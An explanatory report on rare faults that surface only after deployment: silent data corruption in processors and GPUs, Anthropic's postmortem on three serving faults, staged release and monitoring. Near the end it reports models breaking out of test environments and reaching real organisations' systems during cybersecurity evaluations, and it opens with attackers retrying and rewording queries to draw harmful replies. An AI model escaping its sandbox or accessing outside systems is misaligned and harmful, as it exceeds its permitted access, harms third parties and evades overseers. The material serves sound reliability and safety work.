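Attackers are a harder problem because they learn from the model's replies. The Gumbel-tail method treats deployment as n independent draws from a fixed distribution, but an attacker who finds a query with a 5% chance of success can send it 50 times, for a 92% chance of at least one success. They can also share the query or improve its wording. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording that isn't meant to trick the model can make a harmful reply far more likely, and a forecast based on the original wording would not account for that increase.

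Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and refitting the line as real queries arrive. This would detect gradual changes in use, and the developer could see the top score rising before a failure occurs. It would give little warning of an attack that works the first time someone tries it.

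## Rare faults found only in operation

Some faults appear only once a system is in use, because they need one particular chip, an unusual mix of traffic or a very large number of runs. Data-centre operators, for example, have found that about one processor in a thousand sometimes gives wrong answers despite passing the manufacturer's tests.

### A processor core that lost files

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers at Facebook, now Meta, traced the problem of files missing from a database to a single core, one of the computing units in a processor. The software calculated each file's size before decompressing it and skipped any file of size zero. Core 59 of one machine sometimes calculated zero for files that weren't empty. It always returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, but it correctly returned 142 for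 1.1⁵². The machine's logs showed no errors.

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes a wrong result and the program finishes without any sign of a problem. It usually comes from a physical defect in an individual chip, unlike the Pentium division bug, which was the same fault in every affected chip. The defect may cause errors only for certain instructions and data, or only at certain temperatures, voltages and clock speeds. It may also develop after months of use.

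Google reported the same problem that year in *Cores that don't count*. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines and called them "mercurial cores". Google noticed them when a harmless code change made certain instructions more frequent and a small number of servers began to produce wrong results, according to a reader's summary of the paper (kevins981, 2021, *#18 Cores that don't count*). Facebook's engineers tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors.

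### Why factory tests miss them

In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres have defects that factory tests missed, while the industry expected 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of machine. Newer generations undergo more factory testing but were not clearly better. Meta (2025) also gives a rate of about one in 1,000 devices.

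Google ran many tests on processors it already knew to be faulty. The median processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. If the errors come at random, a tester needs about five months to have a 95% chance of seeing one, by the rule of three. Manufacturers often consider it impractical to test a processor for more than several minutes. A test that used the right instructions and data would find the fault much faster, but the tester doesn't know what they are. The median describes only the faulty processors Google had caught, and those it hadn't caught may fail less often.

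### Effects on large training runs

Developers train large language models on thousands of GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel. If one in 1,000 is faulty, a cluster of 16,000 contains about 16 faulty ones. The GPUs combine their results at every training step, so one chip's errors can spread to the whole model.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, cite a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs in which hardware failed every 2.78 hours. Silent data corruption caused about 1.4% of those failures, or about one every eight days. Google saw one case every one to two weeks. Both figures include only detected cases.

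Some errors are easy to notice because they turn a value into "not a number", a code for an invalid result, which spreads through later calculations and can stop the cluster. Errors that stay within a plausible range are harder to spot, and Meta warns that their effects can take weeks or months to appear. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss, the measure of prediction error that developers watch during training, can stay much the same while the model's weights drift away from their correct values. The resulting model isn't necessarily worse, but if it is, developers may not be able to tell from the loss.

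Engineers also tend to blame the software first. In one case at ByteDance, where many of Zheng's team work, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). The loss jumped in six of the runs, and the later jumps came at different steps from the earlier ones. An ordinary software bug would usually recur at the same point, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the affected machines offline to look for a faulty GPU.

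Zheng and colleagues studied 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of such devices, because many erred only in particular operations or on particular ranges of numbers. Only 25% of the faults appeared before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after it. The researchers attribute the late faults to wear. The timing alone is weak evidence of wear, since a GPU that was faulty from the start but rarely erred would also be found late. But the error rate typically rose once a GPU had begun to fail, which suggests that the hardware was deteriorating.

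### Searching a running fleet

Operators can take a machine out of service and test it thoroughly, or run very short tests alongside its normal work. Meta does both. Its Fleetscanner tool tests machines during maintenance and covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days. Its Ripple tool runs tests that last from milliseconds to seconds and covers the fleet in days. The Cyber Post reports that the short tests found 70% of the fleet's data corruptions within 15 days. Out-of-service tests took six months to find the same ones, but also found others. Meta (2022) therefore recommended using both.

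Fuzzing can generate the tests. *SiliFuzz* (2021), a Google project, fuzzes processor simulators to build test programs, then runs them on many machines and compares the results. If one machine's results differ from the others', it probably has a physical defect. Comparing only machines of the same type could miss a design bug, because the bug would affect all of them.

A faulty core may also crash programs, so operators can look for patterns in the crashes. Google flags a core if, within 30 days, its machine's operating system has crashed at least five times, in at least three different functions, with at least 80% of the crashes on that core. This pattern helps distinguish faulty cores from software bugs, which usually crash the same function on any core. More than 70% of the flagged cores turned out to corrupt data silently, and fewer than 10% were false alarms.

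Redundant computation means doing the work twice and comparing the results, so checking everything this way at least doubles the work. A defective chip keeps making errors, so an operator can check only a small sample of the work and still catch the chip eventually, though some wrong results will get through first. Google checked 1% of the running time of thousands of training jobs.

An end-to-end check tests the final result that an application depends on, for example by decrypting a file after encrypting it. The check can miss a fault if it runs on the same core that caused the fault. SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* quotes a case from the 2021 Google paper in which a core encrypted data wrongly, but an error in its decryption exactly undid the mistake. The check passed on that core, while other machines decrypted the data to gibberish.

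| Method | What it catches | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Faults that the test programs trigger, including some that need long runs | Machines out of service |
| Short tests beside live work | Many of the same faults, much sooner | Possible slowdown of live work |
| Crash analysis | Faulty cores that also cause crashes | Follow-up tests, and damage before detection |
| Sampled recomputation | Faults that recur | Extra work in proportion to the share checked |
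| Full duplication | Errors that differ between the two runs | At least twice the work |
| End-to-end checks | Wrong final results from any cause | Engineers must write checks for each application |

Google reported how it found the defective machines among one widely used type of server. A few days of testing before deployment found 12%, and later tests found another 29%. Crashes and other suspicious events revealed 49%, and checks built into applications revealed the last 10%. Problems in use, rather than tests, therefore exposed 59% of the defective machines. Each method could find only machines that the earlier ones had missed, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

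Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter to find faulty GPUs that are hard to identify. It makes training exactly repeatable so that a run can be replayed, divides the cluster into two groups that process the same data, and compares their intermediate results. This adds 3% to the running time and narrows the search to a small group of GPUs, which the tool then examines in detail. Comparing results after every operation on the whole cluster would add 684%. SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents and cut diagnosis time from days to less than an hour. However, it starts only after someone notices an anomaly, and the rarest fault they measured appeared in one replay in 100 million.

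Other researchers try to limit the damage during training. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious updates to the model and repeat the latest step when they find one. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, protect the calculations in which errors do the most lasting harm, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Both groups used models with at most about 1.3 billion parameters, and Xia and colleagues inserted the faults deliberately, so it is unclear how well these methods handle real defects in a large cluster.

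### Three faults that degraded Claude's answers

Software faults can also be specific to certain hardware and appear only under live traffic. In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the software that runs the models.

| Fault | Began | Share of requests affected | Correction |
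| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong routing | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix released from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Not published | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Approximate top-k | 25 or 26 August | Not published | Rolled back from 4 September |

The routing fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers caused many more to be misrouted. After one request reached the wrong server, the user's later requests were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

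The second fault was a configuration error on Anthropic's TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belonged in the text. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

### How the approximate top-k fault arose

When Claude picks the next token, the software considers only the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their total probability to reach a limit such as 0.99. This requires sorting the probabilities, which are spread over many chips. To save time, Anthropic used approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the k most probable tokens but may make mistakes near the bottom of the list. Such mistakes should hardly matter, because the software rarely picks those tokens.

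In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when it was set to always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround. They later found that the model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into TPU instructions, converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. As a result, different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable.

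In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one step finds the maximum with 32-bit numbers and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.4010, the software discards the most probable token.

In late August 2025, Anthropic released new code that corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug, which made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The bug could cause the most probable token to be dropped.

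The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too.

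### Why the tests and staged release missed these faults

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final answer can miss the fault.

A routing fault that affects few requests would barely change a benchmark score. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. Chance alone gives this score a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server and the model fails all of them, the score falls by about 0.6 points, which is about half the standard error.

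Staged release had a different weakness with the routing fault. The fault became serious only when Anthropic later changed how it distributed traffic, and a small trial on 5 August could not have included that change. User reports were also hard to interpret because the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations.

Anthropic switched to exact top-k, although it is slightly slower, and added tests for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the live service. Differential testing would check for the third fault more directly by comparing approximate and exact top-k on TPUs at many batch sizes. It would catch a dropped token even when Claude's final answer was good.

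### Rare incidents found in old logs

A review of stored records can find failures that nobody noticed at the time. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, in which a model reached the systems of a real organisation. The evaluations were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it available.

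The earliest incident was in April, about three months before the review. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting its review, so most of the delay was because nobody had looked.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen records would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. A targeted search is far more efficient, but the reviewers must know what to look for, and the logs must contain it.

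### Limiting harm after release

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and tries a new version on 1% of them for one day. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 will cause about ten failures in the trial, compared with 1,000 a day after full release. A fault that affects one in 10 million has only a 1% chance of appearing in the trial, but will occur about once a day after full release. Staged release tests the new version on real traffic, but its sample size limits which faults it can find, as with any other test.

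Monitoring and rollback reduce the number of failures by shortening the time before someone intervenes. With the more common fault in this example, an operator who reacts within an hour of full release will have about 40 failures, and one who takes 30 days will have 30,000. Reacting quickly helps a great deal if each failure is a poor answer that the user can ask for again, but much less if the first failure reveals a secret or destroys the only copy of a file.

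Rollback also requires a good earlier state to return to. If silent corruption goes unnoticed, training continues to save corrupted checkpoints. Zheng and colleagues estimate that when a fault has a 0.01% chance of visibly affecting the loss at each step, at least ten checkpoints may be corrupt before anyone notices the fault. Removing Google's faulty encryption core could have caused a worse problem, because the data it had encrypted might have become unreadable.

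Containment restricts what a system can affect, so it can limit harm even when nobody notices the failure. Operators of training clusters, for example, remove suspect machines before they damage another job. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes health checks at Meta that run every five minutes and take failing machines out of use. These checks look for visible problems such as an unreachable GPU, so they can miss a chip that appears healthy but computes wrong results.

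Barriers can fail unnoticed too. Anthropic reports that its evaluations ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, which limited what the models could affect there. But the barrier to the internet was missing, and neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It plans to expand its monitoring and scrutinise its partners' systems more rigorously. Trying to connect to an outside address from within each test environment is an easy way to check for this fault, as long as someone repeats the check whenever the configuration changes.
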